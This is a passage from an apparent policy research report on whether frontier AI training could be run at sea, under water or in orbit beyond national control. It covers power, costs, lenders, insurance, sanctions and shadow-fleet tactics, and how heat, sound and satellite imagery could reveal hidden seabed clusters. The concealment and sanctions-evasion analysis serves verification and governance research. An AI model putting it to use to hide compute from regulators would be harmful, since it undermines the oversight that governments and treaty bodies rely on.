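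Sales records for generating equipment would be more useful for finding a cluster than refusing to sell the equipment would be for stopping it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests looking for hidden data centers through suppliers' documents, because a data center needs many specialised components besides chips. Five manufacturers account for 94% of the generating equipment that Thomas could identify, so their order books would list most buyers of new machines, but not buyers of used ones.

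### Fuel at sea

Generating 150 megawatts on a ship is routine. The largest of Karpowership's floating power plants can produce 470 megawatts. The difficulty is fuel, because a ship has no pipeline. Liquefied natural gas (LNG) releases about 50 megajoules per kilogram when it burns, so at 40% efficiency the cluster would use

150 MW ÷ 0.40 × 86,400 s ÷ 50 MJ/kg ≈ 650,000 kg,

or 650 tonnes a day. A refuelling vessel with a 7,500-cubic-metre tank carries about 3,400 tonnes, so it would have to call every five days. Anyone tracking ships would notice the traffic, and the states where it loaded could stop it.

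An ocean-going LNG carrier would need far fewer trips, since it holds about 78,000 tonnes, enough to power the cluster for 120 days. A record training run of 165 days would burn about 107,000 tonnes, which two such ships could deliver. Heavy fuel oil is easier to store and buy than LNG. Diesel engines with 45% efficiency would burn about 720 tonnes of it a day to power the cluster, and a single large oil tanker could carry enough for the whole run.

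Governments can normally restrict a cluster's fuel supply throughout its operation, but if the operator buys all the fuel in advance, they can do so only at the time of purchase, when suppliers and governments may not know what the fuel is for. An embargo would be more effective against a cluster meant to run for years, but it would still need the main exporters to cooperate. China has bought LNG from a Russian plant under US sanctions since August 2025, so a cluster that Beijing or Moscow favoured could probably find a supplier.

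### Solar panels and batteries

An operator who wanted no fuel at all could use solar panels and store electricity for the night. Forethought assumes a good site on land, where each continuous kilowatt takes 4,643 watts of panels and 80 kilowatt-hours of batteries. For the reference cluster this comes to

150,000 kW × 4,643 W ≈ 700 MW of panels, and
150,000 kW × 80 kWh = 12 GWh of batteries.

The solar and battery system would need about 3,100 of the Tesla battery containers that Meta plans to use at a site in Ohio, where it will have 176. The system would cost $20,307 per kilowatt of continuous power, or $3 billion in total, about as much as the cluster's chips. Forethought spreads this cost over the 43.8 megawatt-hours that each kilowatt would supply in five years, which gives $463 per megawatt-hour. An operator who kept the panels for 20 years would pay much less per megawatt-hour, while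 one who wanted the system for a single training run would pay the full $3 billion.

Batteries make up 69% of the cost because Forethought requires power more than 99.9% of the time, including through several cloudy days. A training run can pause, so an operator might accept less. With 16 kilowatt-hours of storage per kilowatt, enough for a long night, Forethought's prices would give

$5,107 (panels) + 16 × $175 (batteries) + $1,200 (other) ≈ $9,100 per kilowatt,

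or about $208 per megawatt-hour, before counting the days when the chips stood idle.

Using a gas turbine to cover bad weather is cheaper still. For a cluster of this size, Forethought's version has 525 megawatts of panels, 12 hours of storage and a turbine that runs 10% of the time, and it costs $128 per megawatt-hour. At the efficiency assumed above, the turbine would burn about 10,700 tonnes of LNG in 165 days, which a small tanker could deliver in a few trips or a larger ship in one. An operator could therefore be nearly independent of fuel suppliers for much less than $463 per megawatt-hour.

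China, the main supplier of panels and battery cells, could not withhold the electricity once it had delivered them. But the panels would be hard to hide. Forethought estimates that 100 gigawatts of solar-powered data centers would need 5,000 to 10,000 square kilometres, which implies 7.5 to 15 square kilometres for the reference cluster. Even packed edge to edge at 200 watts per square metre, the panels alone would cover 3.5 square kilometres, about the deck area of 175 supertankers. Solar power is therefore plausible in a desert, where the host state has full authority, but very awkward on the high seas.

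### Wind and waves

If offshore wind turbines produced half their rated output on average, the cluster would need about twenty 15-megawatt turbines, plus storage or a backup for calm weather. No coastal state controls wind power beyond its exclusive economic zone, but the sea there is usually too deep for fixed foundations. Norway's Hywind Tampen, one of the largest floating wind farms, has a capacity of 88 megawatts. It meets about a third of the power demand of oil and gas platforms about 140 kilometres from shore, and gas turbines supply the rest.

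Computing ventures at sea are much smaller. The underwater data center off Shanghai, which draws most of its electricity from an offshore wind farm, has a planned capacity of 24 megawatts. It is in Chinese waters, so the Chinese government has authority over both the servers and their power supply. Panthalassa's wave-powered units would be harder to control from outside because they need no fuel or cable, so their flag state could not cut off their electricity. Nobody has yet built wave power on the scale of the reference cluster.

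### Floating reactors

Russia operates the world's only floating nuclear power plant, the *Akademik Lomonosov*, a barge with two reactors that has supplied power to the Arctic port of Pevek since 2020. It generates 70 megawatts, so two such plants would fall just short of the cluster's needs. Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company, runs the plant, supplies its fuel, and is building larger units of about 106 megawatts for a copper mine in the same region. Core Power, a British company, hopes to build floating plants in shipyards by the mid-2030s. For now, an operator who wanted a reactor at sea would have to persuade the Russian government to provide one.

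The barge goes about three years between refuellings, so a reactor could power a record training run without fuel deliveries. It could run at night and in calm weather, which would make it the most convenient power source for a cluster on the high seas. But nuclear power is subject to far more oversight than a utility connection. The flag state must approve the reactor, and the operator must give a safety assessment to the government of any port the vessel visits. The international safety code for nuclear merchant ships dates from 1981, and the International Maritime Organization has begun to revise it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is also working on licensing and inspection rules for civilian reactors at sea.

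The inspections, called safeguards, check that nobody diverts nuclear fuel to weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state without nuclear weapons must accept them on all its peaceful nuclear material, including in activities "carried out under its control anywhere", so the duty continues outside territorial waters. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands have all joined the treaty as states without nuclear weapons, so a reactor barge flying one of their flags should be open to IAEA inspectors. The inspectors would be there to account for uranium and would have no mandate to report on AI training, but they would almost certainly notice a ship with 100,000 chips on board.

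The exception is a state that already has nuclear weapons. The treaty does not oblige Russia, China or the United States to accept safeguards on their own reactors, and their navies run reactors at sea, out of sight for months. Any of them could power a cluster under its own flag without admitting inspectors. To do the same, a company or smaller state would have to break the treaty or find one of these powers to protect it.

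### Solar power in orbit

Panels in a suitable orbit get almost constant sunlight, so the cluster would need hardly any batteries. Forethought assumes that cheap silicon panels lose 8% of their output a year, and enlarges the array by half to offset five years of wear. Each continuous kilowatt then takes 1,597 watts of panels, which weigh 17.56 kilograms and cost $1,198. For 150 megawatts, the panels would cover about 1.2 square kilometres and weigh 2,600 tonnes, about 18 Starship loads. The table adds the launch cost and divides the total by the same 43.8 megawatt-hours as before, but leaves out the rest of the satellite.

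| Power supply | Cost per continuous kW | Cost for 150 MW | Cost per MWh over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar and batteries on land | $20,307 | $3.0 billion | $463 |
| Solar with gas backup on land | $5,590 | $0.8 billion | $128 |
| Orbit, at today's $1,500 per kg | $27,538 | $4.1 billion | $629 |
| Orbit, at $250 per kg | $5,588 | $0.8 billion | $128 |
| Orbit, at $93 per kg | $2,831 | $0.4 billion | $65 |

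At today's launch prices, power in orbit would cost an operator about a third more than the most expensive option on land. At Forethought's break-even launch price of $250 per kilogram, an operator could use orbital power to avoid relying on a utility or a fuel supplier at no extra cost.

Every power source on Earth gives some government leverage over the supply. Gas depends on exporters and permits, and reactors are subject to safeguards. Solar and wind farms large enough for the cluster would need sites controlled by a host or coastal state, unless it becomes possible to build them on the high seas. Solar panels in orbit would lose only about 4% of their output during a 165-day run, and no outside supplier could cut off their power. Governments could still refuse to allow the launches, and the state of registry could order the operator to shut down.

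Outsiders could also estimate how much computing a satellite might do from the area of its solar panels, which limits its power. This estimate would be cruder than a utility's meter reading, which records the power a site actually uses. A regulator who wanted a way to cut power closer to a utility's would have to require it before launch, for example a government-controlled command that turns the panels away from the Sun.

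## Capital, insurance and sanctions

An operator who had found chips, permission and power would still need several billion dollars, and probably insurers and customers. Nearly all potential funders, insurers and customers live under a government that could forbid them to deal with the operator. How much that matters depends partly on how much the project costs.

### What a cluster costs on land and in orbit

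Forethought modelled the cost of building a gigawatt of AI computing and running it for five years in six settings. Computing equipment costs $25.6 billion in all six, so the totals differ only in power, cooling, buildings, upkeep and launch. The last column scales the totals to the 150 to 200 megawatts of the reference cluster.

| Setting | Five-year total per GW | Of which not computing equipment | Reference cluster |
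|---|---|---|---|
| Land, grid power | $37.6 billion | $12.0 billion | $5.6–7.5 billion |
| Land, solar with gas backup | $36.8 billion | $11.2 billion | $5.5–7.4 billion |
| Land, solar and batteries | $42.5 billion | $16.9 billion | $6.4–8.5 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $250 per kg | $48.2 billion | $22.6 billion | $7.2–9.6 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $100 per kg | $35.0 billion | $9.4 billion | $5.3–7.0 billion |
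| Orbit, launch at $50 per kg | $30.3 billion | $4.7 billion | $4.5–6.1 billion |

Off-grid compute costs no more than grid-connected compute if the operator is willing to burn some gas. Orbital compute becomes the cheapest option once launch costs fall to about $100 per kilogram.

Forethought spreads the cost of buildings and power plants on land over 20 years and counts only five years of it, but it writes satellites off after five years. It also adds 38% to the cost of everything in orbit except the chips, because operators can't replace failed chips there and the panels and radiators that served them go to waste. Without that addition, the $250 scenario would cost about $42 billion, roughly the same as solar and batteries on land.

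These assumptions suit a company that sells computing for years. An operator who wanted a single record run would lose few chips in 165 days and could avoid most of the 38%. On land, the same operator would have to pay for the whole building at once. Epoch AI estimates construction costs, including computing equipment, at about $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power, or $4.5 billion to $6 billion for the reference cluster.

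Newer chips would reduce the bill. Nvidia's Blackwell does about two and a half times as much arithmetic as an H100, so 40,000 of them would match the reference cluster. At 72 chips to a rack and 120 kilowatts per rack, they would draw

40,000 ÷ 72 × 120 kW ≈ 67 MW,

which would cost about $2.5 billion at Forethought's price for a grid-connected site. A small site would probably cost somewhat more per megawatt. Epoch AI puts the annual cost of a one-gigawatt US site at $8.5 million per megawatt, against $10.8 million in its earlier model of a 100-megawatt site, though newer servers explain part of the difference.

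### Why estimates for orbit disagree

Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Data Centers*, leaves the chips out, since a data center needs them wherever it is. He asks how much a satellite may cost before it exceeds the price of the power supply, cooling and buildings it replaces. Orbit can compete only if, for each kilowatt of computing,

(launch cost per kg + building cost per kg) × kg per kW + communications + operations ≤ cost of infrastructure on land.

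He assumes that infrastructure on land costs $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt and that a satellite weighs about 40 kilograms per kilowatt. To match the cost on land, building and launching the satellite could together cost at most $250 to $1,000 per kilogram, before communications and operations.

Forethought's satellites weigh about the same, since 145 Starship flights for half a gigawatt works out at 43 kilograms per kilowatt. The two estimates differ mostly over what a satellite costs to build. Forethought's solar arrays cost about $68 per kilogram to make. Turyshev's building cost also includes assembly, testing and a share of development, and he does not predict its value. If it came to $600 per kilogram, building in orbit would cost more than a $20,000-per-kilowatt site on land, even if launches were free. The short life of satellites raises the cost further. By his calculation, if 10%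 of them failed each year, the computing they delivered over five years would cost 27% more.

In *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, van Berkel (2026) treats launch as a minor expense. He accepts Elon Musk's figure of 10 kilograms per kilowatt, a quarter of Turyshev's, so a gigawatt of capacity would weigh 10,000 tonnes and cost $2 billion to launch at $200 per kilogram. At Turyshev's weight, the launch would cost $8 billion. Van Berkel estimates that building the same capacity on land costs $35 billion to $60 billion.

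Van Berkel objects that links between satellites are too slow for frontier training, which he roughly estimates would cost at least 100 times as much in orbit. Forethought also expects early orbital data centers to be limited to running finished models, but its cost model does not include a penalty for slow links. If he is right, the orbital rows of the table give the price of inference but are of little use for estimating the price of a frontier training run.

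### Who lends money for chips

Until recently, the largest technology companies paid for most of their data centers out of earnings, but that is becoming harder. In an Epoch AI analysis reported by The Decoder, infrastructure spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was growing by about 70% a year, while operating cash flow was growing by 23%. If those trends continued, spending would exceed cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

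Lenders have filled part of the gap by accepting chips as security. On 20 November 2026, Apollo and Goldman Sachs priced about $44 billion of notes to buy Nvidia chips for SpaceX, according to CNA's *Apollo, Goldman lead $44 billion SpaceX GPU debt financing*. A separate legal entity will buy the chips and lease them to SpaceX, as UA.News' *SpaceX raises $44B for Nvidia chips through SPV* explains. Each lease runs for just over five years. Musk said SpaceX's investment-grade credit rating and its revenue from Starlink and launches had helped secure the money, according to Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX Strikes $40B GPU Financing Deal With Apollo*. The chips are for SpaceX's data centers on land.

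Smaller companies rely on their customers' contracts and creditworthiness to borrow. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, was arranging a $4.3 billion loan in late 2026, secured on chips and tied to a contract with Meta. UA.News reports that investor demand for the loan far exceeded the amount on offer. At the same time, CoreWeave's ordinary bonds yielded 16.57%, a sign that investors doubted the company itself. Global Data Center Hub's *How Contracts Turn GPUs Into Investment-Grade Debt* (2026) reports that Lambda, a similar company, got an investment-grade rating for a $1 billion loan backed by two investment-grade customers. City AM's *Nscale bags $1.4bn loan as AI infrastructure shifts to private credit* describes a loan that the British company Nscale can draw only as it installs chips for customers who have already signed.

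Developers can raise much more for a known building with a known tenant. KBRA (2026), a credit rating agency, gave a preliminary investment-grade rating to $14 billion of notes for a 974-megawatt campus in Michigan. An Oracle subsidiary has leased the whole campus, and Oracle guarantees the rent.

Financing on the scale of the reference cluster's cost is also available outside the United States. Zankore, a data center operator in Indonesia, borrowed $3.1 billion and plans to expand tenfold to one gigawatt, which implies about 100 megawatts now. Chuang and Liu report in *Banks chase risky chip loans* that lenders in Asia worry about the chips' future value and about geopolitical tension. Companies will have to do more to prove that their revenue can cover the loans.

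A lender to a cluster built to avoid regulation would struggle to get the kind of protection that lenders have on xAI's Colossus cluster near Memphis. Those lenders have the right to take over the cluster if xAI defaults, and to rent it to other companies until they recover their money. McNulty (2026), in *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth*, doubts that this right is worth much, because a cluster loses value without the staff who know how to run it. At sea, a lender could register a mortgage on the hull, but could ask a court to arrest the ship only if it came into port. A lender could not repossess a satellite, and a 2012 treaty protocol meant to give lenders registered claims on space assets has not yet entered into force.

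Lenders also have to know where the chips are, since they often release money as the equipment arrives and need to check that it is still there. An operator could hardly hide a cluster from regulators while showing it to a syndicate of banks. Finding suitable customers would be even harder. The contracts that make these loans safe come from companies like Meta and Oracle, which have too much business in regulated markets to rent from an operator evading the law. But an operator that had moved to sea only to avoid planning disputes, and had lawful customers, might well find a lender.

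High interest rates alone would not stop the project. Epoch AI's model charges about 24 cents a year for each dollar spent on servers. If an operator had to borrow at the 16.57% yield on CoreWeave's bonds and repay over five years, the charge would be

0.1657 × 1.1657^5 ÷ (1.1657^5 − 1) ≈ 0.31,

or 31 cents. The annual cost of the hardware would rise by less than a third. An operator whom lenders refused at any price would need a government or a very rich backer to pay in full. Peter Thiel's $140 million round for Panthalassa, the wave-power company, would cover about a fortieth of a $5.6 billion cluster.

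### Insurance at sea

Shipowners insure the hull against damage and separately buy protection and indemnity (P&I) cover for liabilities to others, such as pollution, crew injuries and wreck removal. Twelve mutual associations, known as P&I clubs, cover about 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage and share their largest claims. If all twelve refuse a shipowner, the owner has few reputable alternatives.

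Treaties make some of this insurance compulsory. Ships above 1,000 gross tons must be insured against spills of their own fuel, and ships of 300 gross tons or more must be insured for wreck removal. Tankers carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of heavy or crude oil must also be insured against pollution from their cargo. The flag state usually issues certificates proving this insurance, and states that have joined the treaties must require them from ships using their ports, whatever their flag. Flag states and insurers also expect a classification society, a private body that inspects ships, to have approved the vessel. Port officials can turn away or detain a ship without these papers, and its lender can usually call in the loan.

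Port officials would seldom inspect a barge that stayed on the high seas, but its owner would need insurance papers to leave the shipyard, and the tankers that supplied it would need their own at every port. Marine policies usually last 12 months, more than twice as long as a record training run, but many suspend cover if paying a claim would break sanctions, so the barge could lose its insurance midway. The chips would keep running, but the owner would bear the whole loss if the barge sank.

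A lack of insurance reportedly ended one attempt to live outside national rules. In late 2020 Ocean Builders, the company behind the seastead off Phuket, bought the cruise ship *Pacific Dawn* for a reported $9.5 million. It renamed the ship *Satoshi* and planned to moor it off Panama as a home for cryptocurrency enthusiasts. In December, while the ship was still on its way, the company cancelled the project, saying it could not get insurance.

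The ship itself was sound enough to insure. A British cruise line later bought it, and it has carried passengers as the *Ambience* since 2022. The insurers therefore probably objected to the owners or their plan. But the account of their objection comes mostly from the company, which also faced a pandemic and high running costs. A barge full of chips would have a small crew and no residents, so its liabilities would be easier to insure than those of a floating town.

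### Insurance in orbit

Launch companies in the United States must insure against harm to third parties, up to an amount the FAA calculates for each licence, which the law caps at $500 million. The US government has a scheme to cover larger claims up to a further limit, because a 1972 convention makes a launching state liable for damage its space objects do on the ground. Insuring the satellite itself is optional unless a lender requires it. SpaceX has generally left its Starlink satellites uninsured, since it can afford to lose some.

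An operator who did want insurance would have to buy it from a small market that collects roughly half a billion dollars in premiums a year. Forethought's weight figures imply 44 to 58 flights for the reference cluster, so each rocket would carry an average of $52 million to $68 million of the cluster's $3 billion in chips. That is within the range that insurers cover for a single launch.

Premiums would affect whether orbit can compete. Turyshev counts them among operating costs, and every $1,000 per kilowatt of such costs lowers the sum he allows for launching and building by $25 per kilogram. A one-off premium of 5% on Forethought's $25,600 of computing equipment per kilowatt would be $1,280, so it would take

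1.28 × $25 = $32

per kilogram from an allowance that may be only $250.

### Sanctions

Governments that object to a cluster can act against the people who deal with it, much as Britain did with the radio ships. Sanctions let them do this without passing a new law for each target.

| Tool | What it forbids | Whom it binds | Effect on a cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Entity List | Supplying goods under US export rules without a licence | Sellers anywhere | Cuts off new chips and spares, but leaves money and installed chips alone |
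| Asset freeze | Dealing with the target's money or property | People and companies under the issuing state's jurisdiction | Cuts off banks, insurers and satellite links |
| Secondary sanctions | Business between foreigners and the target, on pain of losing access to US banks | In practice, most foreign banks and large companies | Deters suppliers in countries that have imposed no sanctions |
| Ship listings by the EU and Britain | Port calls, and services such as insurance | Their ports and companies | Isolates the barge and the tankers that supply it |

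In the most recent case involving AI chips, the Commerce Department used only the Entity List, which does not freeze a company's bank accounts or require it to return chips. Newspapers reported in October 2025 that the US was investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company, but the department did not list the company until more than a year later. In that time the reference cluster could have finished two record training runs.

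An asset freeze would hurt an operator more, but it needs a legal basis. The US government would have to fit the operator into an existing programme, such as the one against malicious hacking, or the president would have to declare a new national emergency. The emergency powers law also exempts "information or informational materials". Federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked restrictions on TikTok in 2020. A company that published its model could argue that the exemption covers the model, but the argument would be weaker for the operator's hardware, fuel and bank accounts.

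### The tankers that sail anyway

Hundreds of oil tankers have traded for years despite sanctions. Iran and Venezuela used such ships first. Russia built a much larger fleet after December 2022, when the G7 countries, the EU and Australia barred their companies from shipping or insuring Russian crude sold for more than $60 a barrel. Estimates of this shadow fleet range from about 600 ships to more than 1,000. Owners conceal their identities through shell companies and move their ships between small registries, and some ships fly the flag of a country that never registered them. Russian insurers cover many of the ships, while others have carried forged insurance certificates. By the end of 2025 the EU had listed about 600 vessels, and Russia was still exporting its oil by sea.

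Russia could do this because it had oil that other countries wanted. Refiners in India and China bought the crude at a discount, and Western governments did not try to stop the trade entirely, because they feared a jump in the world price. The ships were also cheap. A tanker 15 to 20 years old cost roughly $30 million to $50 million, and a cargo of 700,000 barrels at $60 is worth

700,000 × $60 = $42 million.

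A ship could therefore carry its own value in oil on one voyage, and its loss made little difference to the fleet.

Sanctions had more effect when buyers feared losing access to the American market. In January 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned about 180 tankers, many of which then stood idle. That month, the company that runs the ports of China's Shandong province barred US-sanctioned tankers.

Russia has also tried to protect some of these ships, with mixed results. In May 2025 it sent a fighter jet when the Estonian navy tried to stop the tanker *Jaguar*, which had no valid flag, and the tanker sailed on to Russia. In December 2025 the US Coast Guard chased the *Bella 1* across the Atlantic. During the chase, the crew painted a Russian flag on the hull, and Russia registered the ship as the *Marinera*. US forces still seized it on 7 January 2026 under an American court warrant, and Russia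 protested but did not fight for it.

A cluster at sea could also use an old hull, but its chips would cost about $3 billion, the price of 60 to 100 old tankers, and a single boarding or storm could destroy the whole investment. Its customers would depend on it less than India depends on Russian oil, since they could rent a legal AI model, while India could not easily replace the oil at the same price. Governments would also have less reason to tolerate the cluster, because closing it would not raise fuel prices. State sponsorship is the shadow fleet advantage that a cluster could most plausibly obtain. Beijing or Moscow could supply a flag, an insurer and a bank, though either could run the same chips at home.

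An operator would give authorities fewer chances to intervene than a tanker owner does. A tanker has to load and unload every few weeks, often passing through narrow straits where navies and coast guards can watch it. The barge would need one fitting-out and perhaps a few fuel deliveries, and its product would be a file of a couple of terabytes that customs officers could not intercept. Sanctions on buyers would not affect an operator who gave the model away, but that operator would have spent billions of dollars with no prospect of revenue, which limits the field to governments and a few very rich people committed to a cause.

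## Whether frontier training could run, and be hidden, under water or in orbit

An operator with enough money and no fear of sanctions would still have to make 100,000 chips work as a single machine for 165 days. That is difficult even in a building full of technicians, and much harder on the seabed or in orbit, where broken parts are hard to reach. Running a finished model there is easier, and most companies planning offshore or orbital computing intend to start with that.

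### Why training is harder to move than inference

A few racks of chips can answer a user's request in seconds, and requests do not depend on one another. Van Berkel thinks a single satellite could soon run a model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. If that satellite failed, another could take over its requests.

Training ties all the chips together. In the usual method, each rack holds a full copy of the model and works on its own share of the text. It then calculates gradients, which show how to change each parameter to improve the model. Before the next step, the racks must average their gradients so that the copies stay identical. Van Berkel's typical figures for a trillion-parameter model are a million tokens (words or parts of words) per step, 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, and 12 bytes per parameter passing between one half of the cluster and the other.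 One step therefore takes

10^12 × 10^6 × 6 = 6 × 10^18 FLOP of arithmetic, and
10^12 × 12 bytes = 12 terabytes of traffic.

The reference cluster performs 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP per second, so it would finish the arithmetic in about 0.17 seconds. Its network would have to carry about 70 terabytes per second between the two halves to keep up.

Parts also fail constantly. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model in 2024 on 16,384 H100s, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 H100s would have

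419 ÷ 54 × (100,000 ÷ 16,384) ≈ 47 a day,

or one every half hour. Each time, the run can restart from its last saved state. If a restart cost five minutes, the cluster would lose about a sixth of its time. The same computing power in 26,000 newer chips might fail only a quarter as often, though each of those chips is more complicated than an H100.

Many interruptions need only a restart, but some need a technician. Common faults include unreliable network connections and chips that drop off the network. Technicians often fix these by cleaning dust off a fibre or by unplugging a transceiver, the small device that turns electrical signals into light, and plugging it back in.

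### Data centers on the seabed

In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) asked whether a state could hide frontier training from a treaty body by placing on the seabed a cluster with the size and power draw of the reference cluster.

An underwater data center consists of steel pods that a crane barge lowers to the seabed. Some designs fill the pod with dry nitrogen and pipe seawater through heat exchangers behind the servers. Others immerse the servers in a nonconductive liquid that carries heat to the pod's walls. The table lists the projects that Teague and colleagues describe. Most of the figures come from the companies or the press, and many have not been independently confirmed.

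| Project | Location and depth | Size | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natick, first phase (Microsoft) | California, 11 m | One rack of about 24 servers | August to December 2015 |
| Natick, second phase (Microsoft) | Orkney, Scotland, 36 m | 864 servers drawing 240 kW, no AI chips of the kind used for training | June 2018 to July 2020; Microsoft ended the project in 2024 |
| Hainan (Highlander) | Southern China, 35 m | Two commercial pods with about 400 servers each | Running; 100 pods planned |
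| Shanghai (Highlander) | Eastern China, not fully submerged | 2.3 MW of a planned 24 MW | Running since May 2026 |
| Jules Verne (Subsea Cloud) | Washington state, 9 m | About 1 MW, by the company's account | No independent evidence that it operates |
| Test capsule (NetworkOcean) | San Francisco Bay, just below the surface | 0.5 MW | Not deployed; two state agencies say it lacks permits |

The reference cluster would need 150 to 200 one-megawatt pods, spread over 3.4 to 18 hectares. Teague and colleagues think two-megawatt pods are more realistic for a future attempt, which would halve the number. But the highest known power draw of any fully submerged pod that has certainly operated is Natick's 240 kilowatts, and the cluster would need 625 to 833 pods of that kind.

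Power would not be a major problem, because submarine cables already carry around a gigawatt, several times what the cluster needs. Cooling is easier than on land because seawater replaces the chillers and cooling towers. Natick's first pod used only 3% of its power for cooling.

The network would be harder to build. Copper cables between racks work over about 3 metres, and the optical cables from racks to the first layer of switches reach about 50 metres, so the racks have to sit close together. Teague and colleagues expect the cluster to need hundreds of first-layer switches and dozens in the layer above, which looks too low. A design they cite for 8,192 chips uses 256 and 36, which scales to about 3,100 and 440 for 100,000 chips. They conclude that a motivated builder could solve the cabling problem at a price, and the extra switches would raise that price without changing the conclusion.

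Repair is the worst obstacle. Less than 1% of Natick's servers failed in two years, about an eighth of the rate on land. Microsoft credited the nitrogen atmosphere and the absence of people bumping into equipment and pulling out cables. But Natick had none of the dense optical links that a training cluster depends on, and Teague and colleagues do not expect nitrogen to make those links more reliable.

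Even if the pods reduced every kind of interruption eightfold, the reference cluster would still have about six a day, or nearly 1,000 over a record run. If a tenth of them needed a technician, crews would have to raise pods about 100 times, or roughly once for every two-megawatt pod in the cluster. Subsea Cloud claims it could retrieve one of its lighter pods in 4 to 16 hours, but nobody has demonstrated this at scale. Each retrieval would also take about 1% of the chips out of the run.

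An operator could install spare links and chips instead, and let software route around the failures. Teague and colleagues think only a well-resourced state that cared more about concealment than efficiency would accept the cost and delay. The operator also couldn't add new chips, which come out every 12 to 18 months, to sealed pods that stay underwater for three to five years.

The pods in the table would not put computing beyond national jurisdiction, because they are in shallow water close to a coast and depend on a cable to shore. The seabed outside every state's continental shelf usually lies kilometres down. The concern is that a state could hide a cluster in its own waters from other governments.

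### Heat, sound and satellite images

The cluster would release 150 to 200 megawatts of heat into the sea, but satellites would rarely detect it. The pods would be about 35 metres down, and currents would spread the heat before it reached the surface. Teague and colleagues estimate that in most open coastal water the warming would be smaller than the natural variation in surface temperature, which is about 0.3 to 0.5°C even in relatively stable seas.

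Calm water would be different. The temperature rise is the heat output divided by the heat capacity of the water and by the volume that flows past each second. For a lake with a slow current of 0.005 metres per second, a cluster 300 metres wide and water that mixes to 35 metres, they calculate

150 MW ÷ (4.18 × 10^6 J/m³·K × 0.005 m/s × 300 m × 35 m) ≈ 0.7°C.

In summer, when only the top 10 metres mix, the warming rises to about 2.4°C. Heat would therefore probably reveal a cluster in a lake or sheltered inlet. Satellites have tracked warm water from a South Korean nuclear plant for up to 100 kilometres, but that plant releases at least about 5,900 megawatts of heat in one place at the surface.

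Sound carries further under water. The electrical transformers in the pods would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, twice the frequency of the electricity supply. Teague and colleagues estimate the total noise at 127 to 147 decibels on the underwater scale, against about 156 for an offshore wind turbine, though they warn that their figure could be wrong by 15 decibels either way. The US Navy's long-range listening network would be little help in detecting the pods, because it relies on a deep layer of the ocean that carries sound for hundreds of kilometres, and the pods would be in shallow water.

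A floating sensor would have to be within about 5 to 20 kilometres of the cluster to record its hum. That is usually inside the 22-kilometre territorial sea, where the coastal state could object to the sensor. Even a good recording would not identify a data center, since ships' generators, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies. A small underwater drone with sonar could confirm whether the source was a data center. At two megawatts per pod, the cluster would cover only 1.7 to 9 hectares, which a drone could survey in a few passes. But a state hiding a cluster would probably detect the drone, so inspectors would need a treaty right to use one.

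Optical satellites cannot photograph working pods at that depth, and radar satellites get almost no echo from a submerged object. Both types can detect the cluster's construction. Only 14 to 17 countries can design and build full-sized submarines, which takes the same skill as making large pressure vessels, and the shipyards are big and well known. About 60 ships lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay heavy power cables. Merchant ships broadcast their position, and radar satellites can find those that stop broadcasting. However, a state could finish the work before monitoring began or pass it off as an ordinary commercial project.

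Teague and colleagues conclude that a finished cluster might escape notice completely, but that construction or maintenance would be much more likely to reveal it. Repairs would therefore be a risk as well as a burden for the operator, since each crane barge that raised a pod would give satellites another chance to locate the cluster.

Teague and colleagues think a state that wanted to hide a cluster would more likely do it on land, either underground or in what looked like an ordinary industrial building. Trucks could deliver equipment and technicians could come and go without attracting attention. A land site might be easier to find once it was running, but they expect the difficulty of hiding marine construction to outweigh that. This is a judgement, since they did not analyse land sites in the same detail. It fits Koopmanschap and Barten's finding that a search could miss even a very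 large site on land if it were disguised. Teague and colleagues still recommend that intelligence agencies follow underwater computing and study how to detect it, partly because factories may one day mass-produce the pods.

### How large an orbital training cluster would be

SpaceX's product page *Starmind* reports that the company's first AI satellite, AI1, would supply its chips with 120 kilowatts on average and 150 at peak, and provide 70 kilowatts per ton of satellite. Musk compared it to a single Nvidia server rack, according to TechSpot. More recent figures are higher. Live Trading News' *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts* reports an average of 175 kilowatts, a peak of 250, and a target in SpaceX's prospectus of more than 100 kilowatts per tonne.

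Turyshev, of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, is less optimistic. He estimates 34 to 59 kilograms per kilowatt, or 17 to 29 kilowatts per tonne. The table applies each set of figures to the reference cluster's 150 to 200 megawatts, at 100 tonnes per flight, the payload that Live Trading News gives for the current Starship design.

| Figures used | Satellites | Tonnes | Starship flights |
|---|---|---|---|
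| SpaceX's product page: 120 kW each, 70 kW per tonne | 1,250–1,670 | 2,140–2,860 | 22–29 |
| Later reports: 175 kW each, 100 kW per tonne | 860–1,140 | 1,500–2,000 | 15–20 |
| Turyshev: 100 kW each, 34–59 kg per kW | 1,500–2,000 | 5,100–11,800 | 51–118 |

A long training run depends on a satellite's average power, so dividing by the peak of 250 kilowatts, which gives only 600 to 800 satellites, would undercount them. The satellite counts may still be a little high, because part of the reference cluster's power goes to cooling equipment that a satellite mostly does without. The satellites' weights are harder to check, since SpaceX has not yet flown a satellite of this kind. Starship also has not carried a full 100 tonnes to orbit.

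Newer chips would shrink the cluster. Nvidia's Kyber Galaxy, the computer it designed with SpaceX, links 72 of its latest chips and weighs about half a tonne, according to Mediasat's *Nvidia unveils supercomputer for orbital data centers* (2026). Live Trading News calculates that a 175-kilowatt satellite could power about one such system, though Nvidia has not said how many each satellite will carry. The 26,000 new chips that would match 100,000 H100s would then need

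26,000 ÷ 72 ≈ 360 satellites.

At 100 kilowatts per tonne they would weigh about 630 tonnes, or six to seven flights.

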